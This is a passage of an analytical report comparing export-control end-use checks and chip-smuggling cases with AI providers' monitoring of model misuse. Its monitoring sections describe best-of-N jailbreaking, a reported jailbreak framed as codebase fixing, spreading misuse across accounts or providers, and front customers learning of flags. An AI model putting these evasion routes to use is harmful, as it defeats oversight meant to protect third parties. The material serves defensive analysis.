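In June the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General followed with an audit of post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. The auditors checked whether officers had carried out all 642 verifications that BIS had approved in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and whether specialists had dealt with the results on time. They found 99 still open in the case system. No one had ever made the visit in 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays,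 specialists had failed to open investigative leads in five cases and to put Chinese companies on the watch list in 13.

BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system can't send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each check to see whether it is overdue. BIS objected to the auditors' conclusion that it had not taken adequate action, arguing that visits are only one part of its enforcement. It agreed to both recommendations.

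Both audits describe the checks as covering less than 1 percent of the items exported each year. For China and Hong Kong the share was far smaller. The 642 verifications came from about 9.3 million exports, so BIS selected roughly one in 14,600. In its reply to the May audit, BIS objected to this kind of comparison because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm produce, harmless. The objection is fair, and a better measure would count only shipments of goods that could help a weapons programme, but neither audit gives that number.

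### Why the failure rate is not the diversion rate

BIS also told the auditors that almost 20 percent of the checks related to Russia and Belarus had not been favorable, and offered this as evidence that the checks work.

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

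The 20 percent combines unfavorable ratings (under 6 percent of the total) with unverified ones (about 14 percent). An unverified check shouldn't count as a discovered diversion, because an empty office may have belonged to a front company or to an honest one that went bankrupt.

Even the 6 percent doesn't measure how much gets diverted, because the specialists chose shipments that already looked suspicious. In an invented example, buyers divert 100 of 10,000 shipments, and BIS checks the 200 most suspicious and finds 40 of the diverted ones. The failure rate is 20 percent, while the true rate of diversion is 1 percent. If BIS checked the 400 most suspicious shipments instead, it might find 50 diversions. The failure rate would drop to 12.5 percent, although BIS would have found more diversions and the amount of diversion would be the same.

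A favorable rating can also be wrong. The buyer may have deceived the officer, or waited until the officer left before selling the machine. The share of unfavorable ratings rose from about 1 percent in 2022 to 7 percent in 2023. The increase could be due to more diversion, better targeting of checks, or officers who had learned what to look for, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

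The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, to check exports of defence goods such as missiles and fully automatic weapons. It gives the same three ratings and relies mainly on embassy staff for the visits. Because it also selects cases by risk, its unfavorable rate is not a reliable estimate of the share of American arms exports that are diverted, and is even less reliable for dual-use goods.

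### The chance that an officer ever comes

A diverter cares instead about the chance of being visited at all. Suppose that BIS inspected 1 percent of shipments, picked at random. A buyer with 20 shipments would have a 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, chance of escaping inspection every time, and so about an 18 percent chance of being inspected at least once. If BIS picked shipments at random at the rate it selected exports to China and Hong Kong, the same buyer's chance of being inspected would be about one in 730.

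These figures assume that an inspection exposes the diversion. If the buyer can fool the officer half the time, the chance of detection falls from 18 percent to about 10. A buyer can also spread the 20 purchases over 20 front companies. The chance of at least one visit stays at 18 percent, but that visit exposes only one firm, and the others can continue unless an investigator connects them.

BIS targets its checks rather than choosing shipments at random, and good targeting greatly changes the odds that a buyer is visited. Suppose BIS can make 100 checks on 10,000 shipments, and its specialists can identify the 1,000 that look riskiest. The table shows the chance that a buyer with 20 shipments receives at least one visit.

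| Use of the 100 checks | All 20 shipments look risky | All 20 look ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 18% | 18% |
| All among the riskiest 1,000 | 88% | 0% |
| 80 among the riskiest 1,000, 20 at random among the rest | 81% | 4% |

Targeted checks are very effective against diverters who look suspicious, but a diverter who has learned what the specialists look for can avoid them entirely. Selecting a fifth of the checks at random would make BIS only slightly less effective against suspicious-looking diverters, and the more careful ones could no longer be sure of escaping a check. BIS also lacks an estimate of diversion among ordinary-looking shipments that doesn't depend on its own suspicions, and several years of random checks would provide one.

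All of this depends on how well the specialists choose which cases to check. If their choices were no better than chance, a diverter would face the 18 percent in the first row, however much effort went into choosing. BIS has no good way to tell how close to chance the choices are, because the eight specialists use different methods and don't record their reasons.

### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

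In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men in the largest chip-smuggling case that BIS has reported. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives the prosecutors' account. The defendants were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of an American server manufacturer that BIS identifies as Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

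According to the prosecutors, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers containing advanced AI chips as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to the buyer through its facilities in Taiwan. The buyer then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China, although nobody involved had an export licence. The buyer bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went on to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

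Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of dummies, or non-working copies. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that, according to prosecutors, an auditor who should have been at another inspection was instead off site, enjoying himself at the front company's expense.

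The US Commerce Department then announced an inspection of its own. Before the officer came, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen the labels and serial-number stickers, attached the ones they needed, and repacked everything in the manufacturer's boxes. The surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment dates the staging to December 2025 and accuses Sun of lying to the officer during the visit. When announcing the charges, prosecutors described the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer believed it.

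Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Super Micro's board, and Chang has not appeared in court, so the charges against both remain allegations. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

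If the prosecutors are right, the scheme got past the company's audit by presenting the right number of boxes with the right serial numbers, which is what an auditor would normally check. Asking the buyer to switch on some of the servers would have been a harder test. The warehouse was also a bad sign. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them would want them running in a data centre. A data centre is also harder to fake than a warehouse because it needs a large power supply.

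The case also shows the weakness of leaving inspection to the seller. Government officers at least don't work for anyone who profits from the sale, whereas Super Micro's compliance staff were checking a customer that one of the company's own founders had allegedly helped invent.

### Eight servers through Japan

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, brought a smaller case on 24 August 2026. They charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting servers built around Nvidia's B300 chips, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the number as eight.

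The prosecutors say that 74 servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong, and 16 went directly. An attempt to send another 56 failed, and those servers are still in Taiwan. The prosecutors allege that some defendants set up a company in Japan to receive goods, and that some built fake websites and falsified information about the buyers.

Taiwanese prosecutors also described the check that should have stopped this, which requires company staff to visit the site of any customer that orders more than eight high-end servers. The consignment through Japan contained exactly eight, so it required no visit. This may be a coincidence, as AP doesn't report that the defendants chose the number to avoid one. But a diverter who knows a fixed threshold can keep each order small enough to avoid a visit. A rule based on a customer's total orders over a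 year, or one that required visits to a few small buyers at random, would be harder to plan around.

For the larger consignments, the check depended on the honesty of the sellers' employees. The prosecutors call an Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and they are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. Nvidia says it is working with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

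### Where a chip is and who is using it

As a technical remedy, some members of the US Congress have proposed making advanced chips report their own location. In one design, a computer at a known site sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers with a signature that only it can produce. The delay shows the greatest distance the chip could be from the computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, nearly 4,000 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 38 milliseconds to answer a computer there. Someone trying to cheat can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up.

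Dummy servers would fail this test because they have no chip to respond. The test could also cover every chip every day, whereas an officer makes about three visits a week. But an unpowered chip in a box wouldn't respond either, so officials would have to decide how long a chip can go without responding before they treat it as evidence of diversion. Smugglers would also have a strong reason to extract a chip's signing key and use it to make another device respond in its place.

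Finding a chip or machine at its declared site is good evidence that the buyer has not resold it, but little evidence of how it is being used. Even a perfect location check would not expose a data centre that keeps every server it bought and rents them to a developer in China, and neither would an officer's visit. Similarly, the Ohio milling machine can cut pump impellers on the day of the visit and rotor parts for the rest of the month.

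### Visiting an AI customer

The provider of a hosted model already has the product and the logs of its use, but a visit could still establish facts about the customer that the logs don't contain, such as whether a firm seeking permission to write attack code has an office, employees and clients. Visits might cost a few thousand dollars each, which would be affordable for the few hundred organisations in a restricted programme but not for ordinary accounts. They would have the same limit as a visit to a data centre, since finding testers in a real office doesn't prove that they are the people using the account.

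An AI provider should find it easier than BIS does to get consent for inspections. BIS has to negotiate with a foreign ministry and can punish a refusal only indirectly, but a provider can write inspections into the contract and suspend the special access of any customer that refuses them.

The unverified rating would be worth copying. A provider that can't confirm a customer's story is under some pressure to judge the customer honest or dishonest, even though it often doesn't know which. It could instead let the customer use the standard model but withhold restricted capabilities until the customer supplies evidence it can confirm. This would delay honest firms somewhat, but impostors wouldn't benefit from being impossible to find.

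AI providers have the same problem with failure rates. If a company investigates the accounts its software has flagged and closes 30 percent of them, it learns how accurate its flags are but not how common misuse is. Random reviews would help much more in a restricted programme, where customers are few and each can do more harm, than among ordinary users. If one ordinary account in 10,000 is abusive, a random review of 1,000 accounts will find no abuse about nine times in ten, so reviewers would learn almost nothing from reading 1,000 people's private conversations.

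## Monitoring use after access is granted

Reading traffic at random is a poor way to find misuse among millions of accounts, so providers of hosted models use software to scan it and pass anything that looks suspicious to staff. Exporters have no such traffic to examine.

### What the provider can see

The provider knows which account sent each request, what the customer asked, what the model replied, and when and how much the account was used. It can also compare accounts, and may find that two share a payment card or send nearly identical text.

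When developers build OpenAI's models into their own software, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. The logs may include requests and answers, and the labels that automated checks attach to them.

This record is most revealing when a customer uses the model as an agent, which runs commands and reads the results itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group used Claude to run phishing campaigns, sort stolen data and rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. Anthropic's investigators could identify more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The Ohio manufacturer would need a camera on the milling machine, recording every part it cut, to know as much about a customer.

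### How a suspicious request leads to a ban

Smaller AI systems called classifiers first screen requests and answers during a conversation. Anthropic sets Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, because a looser setting would let more harmful ones through, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After Amazon researchers found a way around these safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

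Even a good classifier will miss some attacks if it checks each request separately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Suppose, with invented figures, that each variation independently has a 0.5 percent chance of getting past the classifier. After 500 attempts, the attacker has a 92 percent chance of having succeeded at least once. A provider that keeps a record of earlier requests could close the account after 20 near-identical attempts, when that chance is still under 10 percent. If the attempts come from several accounts, the provider has to link the accounts before it can count the attempts together.

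Staff investigate the more serious patterns. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They review the activity, try to work out who is behind it, and ban the accounts. Outside evidence sometimes identifies the people responsible. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already known to security firms. In at least one case, someone had registered an account with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

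Other operators reveal themselves through their requests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running fake social media personas who asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed how they thought about operational security. An inspector visiting a factory would rarely find such a document.

A ban ends the provider's dealings with the user, but other companies and the authorities may also need to know about the user. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with both where appropriate. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US Commerce Department lifted its June restrictions on two models after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to report any malicious activity. This can't mean reporting every banned spammer, so someone still has to decide what is worth reporting.

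OpenAI had to decide whether to alert the police in June 2025, when its software flagged a Canadian user's account and staff reviewed it. OpenAI later told a Canadian minister that it had banned the account but had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that would have met its threshold for telling the police. Eight months later, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reported that OpenAI afterwards found a second account belonging to the shooter.

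The software and the reviewers did notice the misuse on the first account. But a ban doesn't restrain anyone outside the service, and it may not even keep them off it. A lower threshold for calling the police might have helped here, but the police would also have received reports about many people who were writing violent fiction or venting, and would have had to pick out the dangerous ones.

### Eleven million banned accounts

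Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

The total fell after the 1.1 million that Anthropic (2025) reported for late 2024, then rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods. More users, more people opening accounts in bulk, better detection and stricter rules could each explain part of the rise. Anthropic also changed how it describes its enforcement. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but six months later Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. This change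 may explain some of the increase in late 2025, but not the much larger one in 2026, when the description stayed the same.

The bans therefore cover everything from an attempted cyberattack to a subscriber in the wrong country, and their number is a poor measure of dangerous misuse. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 to study attackers' techniques. It included only cases with enough detail to analyse, so the true number is higher, but serious cases may still be a small part of all bans. OpenAI (2025) counted networks, each of which can have many accounts, and reported disrupting more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025.

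Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. It reversed about 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, equal to 3 percent of the number of appeals. In the first half of 2026, it reversed 42,000, or nearly 11 percent (Anthropic, 2026). Either the company made more mistakes or its reviewers became more willing to admit them. The 42,000 reversals equal 0.4 percent of all bans in the period, which probably understates the error rate because many people banned by mistake won't appeal. Anthropic doesn't report appeals over identity checks separately, so the figures don't show how it treats holders of Russian or Chinese passports.

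Some of this publication is compulsory because the EU's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to report on content moderation and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automated detection and user reports.

### Thirty days of conversations

A provider can link requests only if it still has them. Until June 2026, many business customers used Claude under zero data retention, which meant that Anthropic stored neither the prompt nor the answer after replying. When it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for both models on every platform that offered them. Ordinary subscribers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

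Anthropic's stated reason was that some attacks, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, only become visible across many requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The company therefore tried to make successful jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and relied on monitoring as a backup to find and stop any that got through.

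Retention also helps detect stolen accounts, which checks at sign-up cannot prevent. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group took AI access keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of these keys to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks, which is a long time for the theft to go unnoticed. The key's owner may have passed every identity check. Only a change in how the key was used could have revealed the theft.

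By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days but may keep flagged material for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. For a six-month campaign, the company would therefore have only the latest month of traffic, plus anything its software had already flagged.

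Customers disliked the data retention requirement. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, hospitals and law firms had been unable to adopt them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which sets reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its secret questions.

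In September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. Businesses that choose it can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic. Someone still keeps the data, so the headlines about Anthropic dropping retention were only partly right. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready.

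That interim promise fits poorly with the original argument. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it isn't enough to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data. It presumably judged that eligible customers were unlikely to be attackers, and that losing them would be worse than watching them less closely for a few months. Its November documentation still requires 30-day retention for these models and for Fable 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception.

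### What monitoring misses

The logs show what a customer asked for, but often not why. The June jailbreak, for example, essentially consisted, as Anthropic understood it, of asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. A programmer who maintains the code would make the same request, and so would an attacker looking for weaknesses. To tell them apart, the provider needs other evidence, such as who owns the code or what the account did next.

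A provider may not see what a customer does with a model's output outside its platform. If Claude writes a phishing email and the customer copies it into another program, Anthropic doesn't see who receives it. Agents reduce this problem because the model does more of the work itself. Anthropic reports that AI directly carried out or orchestrated most of the cyber operations in its September report. A provider therefore learns more about an attacker who hands over the whole job than about one who only asks for advice.

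Users can also divide work among accounts or providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) said that the company was increasingly finding people who appeared to use several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeated the point with the case of a Chinese influence operator. Each provider then has only part of the record, and that part may look innocent. Sharing intelligence helps after one provider becomes suspicious but does little before then.

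Monitoring is harder still when customers reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or a similar Google service, because the cloud company keeps the retained data. At first AWS, Amazon's cloud business, required customers who wanted Fable 5 to let it share their data with the model's developer. Under AWS's *Data retention*, they now need only permit review by AWS itself. This is better for confidentiality, but if someone used Claude both directly and through AWS, each company would hold only part of the evidence.

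Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work. The period ended in August, and Fable was on sale for only about two months of it. Attackers may have preferred cheaper models with fewer restrictions, and misuse that Anthropic failed to detect would not appear in its report.

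### Whether anyone should be reading

Honest customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material and a drug company's may contain patients' safety reports, and rules often limit who can see either. Stored conversations can also leak or end up in court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

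The providers reply that software can monitor use without showing the content to their staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed one such system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Automated systems examine related requests together, in storage that the customer controls or has encrypted with its own keys. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected risk, while the customer gets the full alert. An OpenAI employee quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* described requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. The system's privacy protections don't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans.

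DeepLearning.AI's article fairly objects that a promise about employees doesn't cover the provider's systems. The provider's software still has to unlock and read the text, wherever it is stored. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its exact criteria for calling something unsafe, so a customer could not tell in advance what might get its conversations flagged.

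Better engineering can solve part of this problem. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes confidential computing, which processes data in protected hardware, and remote attestation, by which a machine proves to an outsider what software it is running. A customer could then check that only the agreed scanner had read its data. Tetali acknowledges open problems, including appeals and software updates. An update may change what the scanner looks for, so a proof about an earlier version is of limited use.

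Moving the review to the customer solves the confidentiality problem but creates another. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, flags go directly to the customer, whose staff handle them. This works when the culprit is a rogue employee or someone using a stolen key, because the customer wants to catch them too. But if the customer is itself a front company, the wrongdoers learn from the flag that their misuse was detected. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic would respond in that case. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on the vetting that decides which customers are eligible.

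OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention on particular models from a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and then to have people read whatever its classifiers flag. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, so a customer with something to hide gets a warning, as it would before a visit from an American export officer.

On balance, the privacy objection is a good argument for short retention of records, published criteria and outside audits. It is a weaker argument for keeping no record of how the most capable models are used, because a provider that reviews each request in isolation will miss attacks spread across many requests.

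### Logs and site visits compared

| | Inspection by a state officer | Monitoring by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A tiny share of shipments | Nearly all traffic, except where contracts or cloud partners limit the view |
| Delay | Often months after delivery | Seconds for a blocked request, sometimes weeks for a pattern |
| Cost | An officer's time and travel for every visit | Computing for every request, staff time for flags, and customers who leave |
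| Evidence | Whether the item is where the buyer said | What the customer asked for and received |
| Independence | The officer doesn't profit from the sale | The provider earns money from the customer |
| Remedy | Listing the buyer, refusing later licences, prosecution | Ending access at once |

Monitoring is clearly better than on-site inspection on coverage and speed, but it has less of an advantage in reversing harm. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, and banning their accounts didn't recover any of it. An inspector who finds that a machine is missing is no better placed to recover it, but the state can at least prosecute the buyer, while the heaviest penalty a provider can impose is to stop selling to the customer.

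The greatest weakness of monitoring is that the seller does the inspecting, rather than a state officer. An AI provider loses almost nothing by wrongly banning someone who pays $20 a month, but it could lose millions by wrongly banning a bank. If it follows its financial interest, it will be too quick to ban individuals and too slow to act against large customers. The published figures don't show whether this happens, because they don't separate individuals from large customers.

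Providers have reasons to be strict, since a serious attack using their model could bring regulation or ruin their reputation. US government researchers have tested Fable's classifiers and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Such tests measure whether the software blocks dangerous requests, not whether staff act on what it flags. The Commerce Department's Inspector General could open BIS's case files and find inspections that nobody had followed up. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which of their cases to publish, and they are unlikely to include an alert that their staff ignored.

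## How front companies divert controlled goods, and how much gets through

Indictments for evading export controls have to describe how the buyer got past the checks. Together with customs records and components recovered from weapons, they show that smugglers of very different goods have used much the same method.

### The parts of a diversion scheme

Suppose a missile institute wants the Ohio milling machine and can't buy it openly. It finds a firm that will buy the machine in its own name and claim an ordinary purpose for it, such as cutting pump parts. The machine goes to a third country that raises little suspicion, and someone there forwards it to the institute with new papers. The buyer, the stated purpose and the destination each satisfy a different check.

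| Part of the scheme | Check it is meant to satisfy | What may still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer with a clean name | Screening against lists | Its owners, its address or its lack of any history |
| A plausible end use | The end-use statement and the seller's questions | Details that a third party can't confirm |
| An intermediary in a third country | Licence rules, which depend on the destination | Trade data showing imports far above local demand |
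| False paperwork | The export filing and any licence review | A call to the end user named in the papers |
| Onward shipment | None before delivery | A later visit, or the item turning up somewhere else |

The third country often matters most, because whether an item needs a licence can depend on its destination. If it needs none for Malaysia, the exporter files no application, so no official checks the buyer against intelligence files or visits it before the shipment. The exporter has to notice any red flags alone, and every document it sees may be genuine except for the line naming the end user.

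Many of the people involved don't know about the scheme. A freight company may believe it is moving pump equipment. The hidden user still has to get money to the seller, and a payment from a company with no evident part in the order is hard to explain. Each extra firm also takes a margin and adds people who might talk to an investigator.

### A Malaysian factory and a ship bound for Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had run Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya wanted a plant with about 10,000 centrifuges, so Khan's network needed someone to make parts in large numbers.

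His deputy, a Sri Lankan businessman named Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, ran a computer company in Dubai. President George W. Bush said in a February 2004 speech that Tahir had used it as a front. In 2001 Tahir arranged for SCOPE, a subsidiary of the Malaysian engineering group Scomi, to make 14 types of component for a trading company in Dubai. In a report published in February 2004, the Malaysian police valued the contract at about $3.4 million and accepted that SCOPE's staff had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

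The order would have passed most of the checks in an ordinary dual-use sale. SCOPE was a real engineering firm with a respectable parent, Dubai is a busy trading port, and to most people a machined aluminium part for a centrifuge looks much like a part for a pump. A specialist might have recognised the parts' purpose from the drawings, but Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer working for the network, supervised production and took the drawings with him when he left. Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law until 2010, so no official had to review the shipments.

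American and British intelligence agencies exposed the scheme. They had been watching the network for years, and in October 2003 they followed a shipment of SCOPE's parts from Dubai onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The owner diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto at the German government's request, and officials there removed five containers of centrifuge components. Libya was already negotiating with the United States and Britain, and announced in December that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme.

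Even that operation missed another container of centrifuge parts, which stayed on the ship. Libya reported the container's arrival to international inspectors in March 2004. Iran had received its first centrifuge designs and parts from the network in the late 1980s, more than a decade before the seizure.

Few of the central figures faced a court. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, received a pardon, and later retracted the confession. Malaysia held Tahir for about four years without trial. A Swiss court convicted Tinner, his brother and his father in 2012 under an agreement with prosecutors.

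### New traders between Western factories and Russia

Khan's network needed special parts made to order, whereas Russia's arms industry after 2022 mostly needed large quantities of ordinary electronics, which are easier to buy and much harder to track.

After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners stopped most exports of advanced electronics to Russia. New traders soon took over part of the business. Azu International registered in Istanbul in March 2022 and, according to a Reuters investigation that December, had sent at least $20 million of electronic components to Russia. A chip's manufacturer may never notice that a trader is new, because the chip can pass through several distributors before the trader gets it.

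Customs data exposed many of these firms. Bloomberg reported that Kazakhstan's recorded exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia rose from about $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022. Analysts can also compare one country's export records with the import records of the destination. If German records show 1,000 routers leaving for Kyrgyzstan and Kyrgyz records show only 400 arriving, some of the missing 600 may have gone to Russia, although differences in timing and classification also produce gaps. Investigators in Ukraine read the markings on components in captured or crashed weapons to trace where the parts came from.

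*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined four American chipmakers whose products kept appearing in Russian weapons: AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. The staff asked the companies for export data on Russia and ten possible transit countries. They found that BIS could afford only limited end-use checks in transit countries whose imports of American chips had jumped. BIS also relied on core computer systems from 2006 and let each chipmaker decide what its compliance programme should contain.

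The staff concluded that enforcement was "a shadow of what it should be". They had good evidence of neglect, but chips in wreckage show only that some got through, not how many Russia would have obtained without the controls.

Three people who sent components used in drones and missile systems to sanctioned Russian firms pleaded guilty in 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Their scheme used two Brooklyn companies, which shipped the goods through countries including Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Prosecutors said investigators had found parts of the same kind in Russian equipment seized in Ukraine. A California firm, Integra Technologies, paid a civil penalty of $3.3 million for exporting transistors and related products to Russia, some of them on the list of items that Russia's weapons makers most want.

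### AI chips through Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore

The smuggling of restricted AI chips to China shares features with both earlier cases. The chips are standard products, like the electronics that reached Russia, but each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and most come from one American company, Nvidia.

In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged four people over Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Janford never took part in a property deal. Two of the defendants allegedly owned the company and used it to buy Nvidia chips, which went to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Fortune (2025) reported from the indictment that the group found customers in China, then placed orders to match. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89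 million from China by wire transfer.

Requiring sellers to question their customers doesn't help when the seller is complicit. An estate agent seeking AI chips was an easy red flag, but prosecutors say that one supplier, the owner of an Alabama electronics company, belonged to the conspiracy.

The Justice Department says 400 older A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, the first containing ten supercomputers and the second containing 50 newer H200 chips. The department didn't disclose in its announcement what first led investigators to Janford.

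The Wire China reports that, in a Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in connection with a ring that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty. Hsu agreed to cooperate with prosecutors, according to Covering Katy News, a local outlet. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu's company bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". The US attorney called Hsu's company a shell with almost no assets. Prosecutors allege that Nvidia's markings were replaced at a US warehouse with those of "SANDKYAN", a brand that doesn't exist, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

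The false name in the Tampa case, Janford, had to pass suppliers' checks, while the false SANDKYAN label in the Houston case would mislead anyone who opened a box on its way out of the country.

In another federal case, the seller's own check stopped the goods. A man named English ordered servers from a California manufacturer in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. According to NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged*, 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English allegedly signed a notice certifying that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

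That month, the manufacturer noticed that one of English's associates worked for a company based in China. It also thought it "odd" that he had copied nobody from the Thai company into their emails, the Justice Department alleges. The chipmaker then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't. The conspirators had been willing to provide the signature and the $20 million, but they apparently couldn't produce a Thai customer for the chipmaker to verify. The check stopped this order but could not stop them from trying another supplier.

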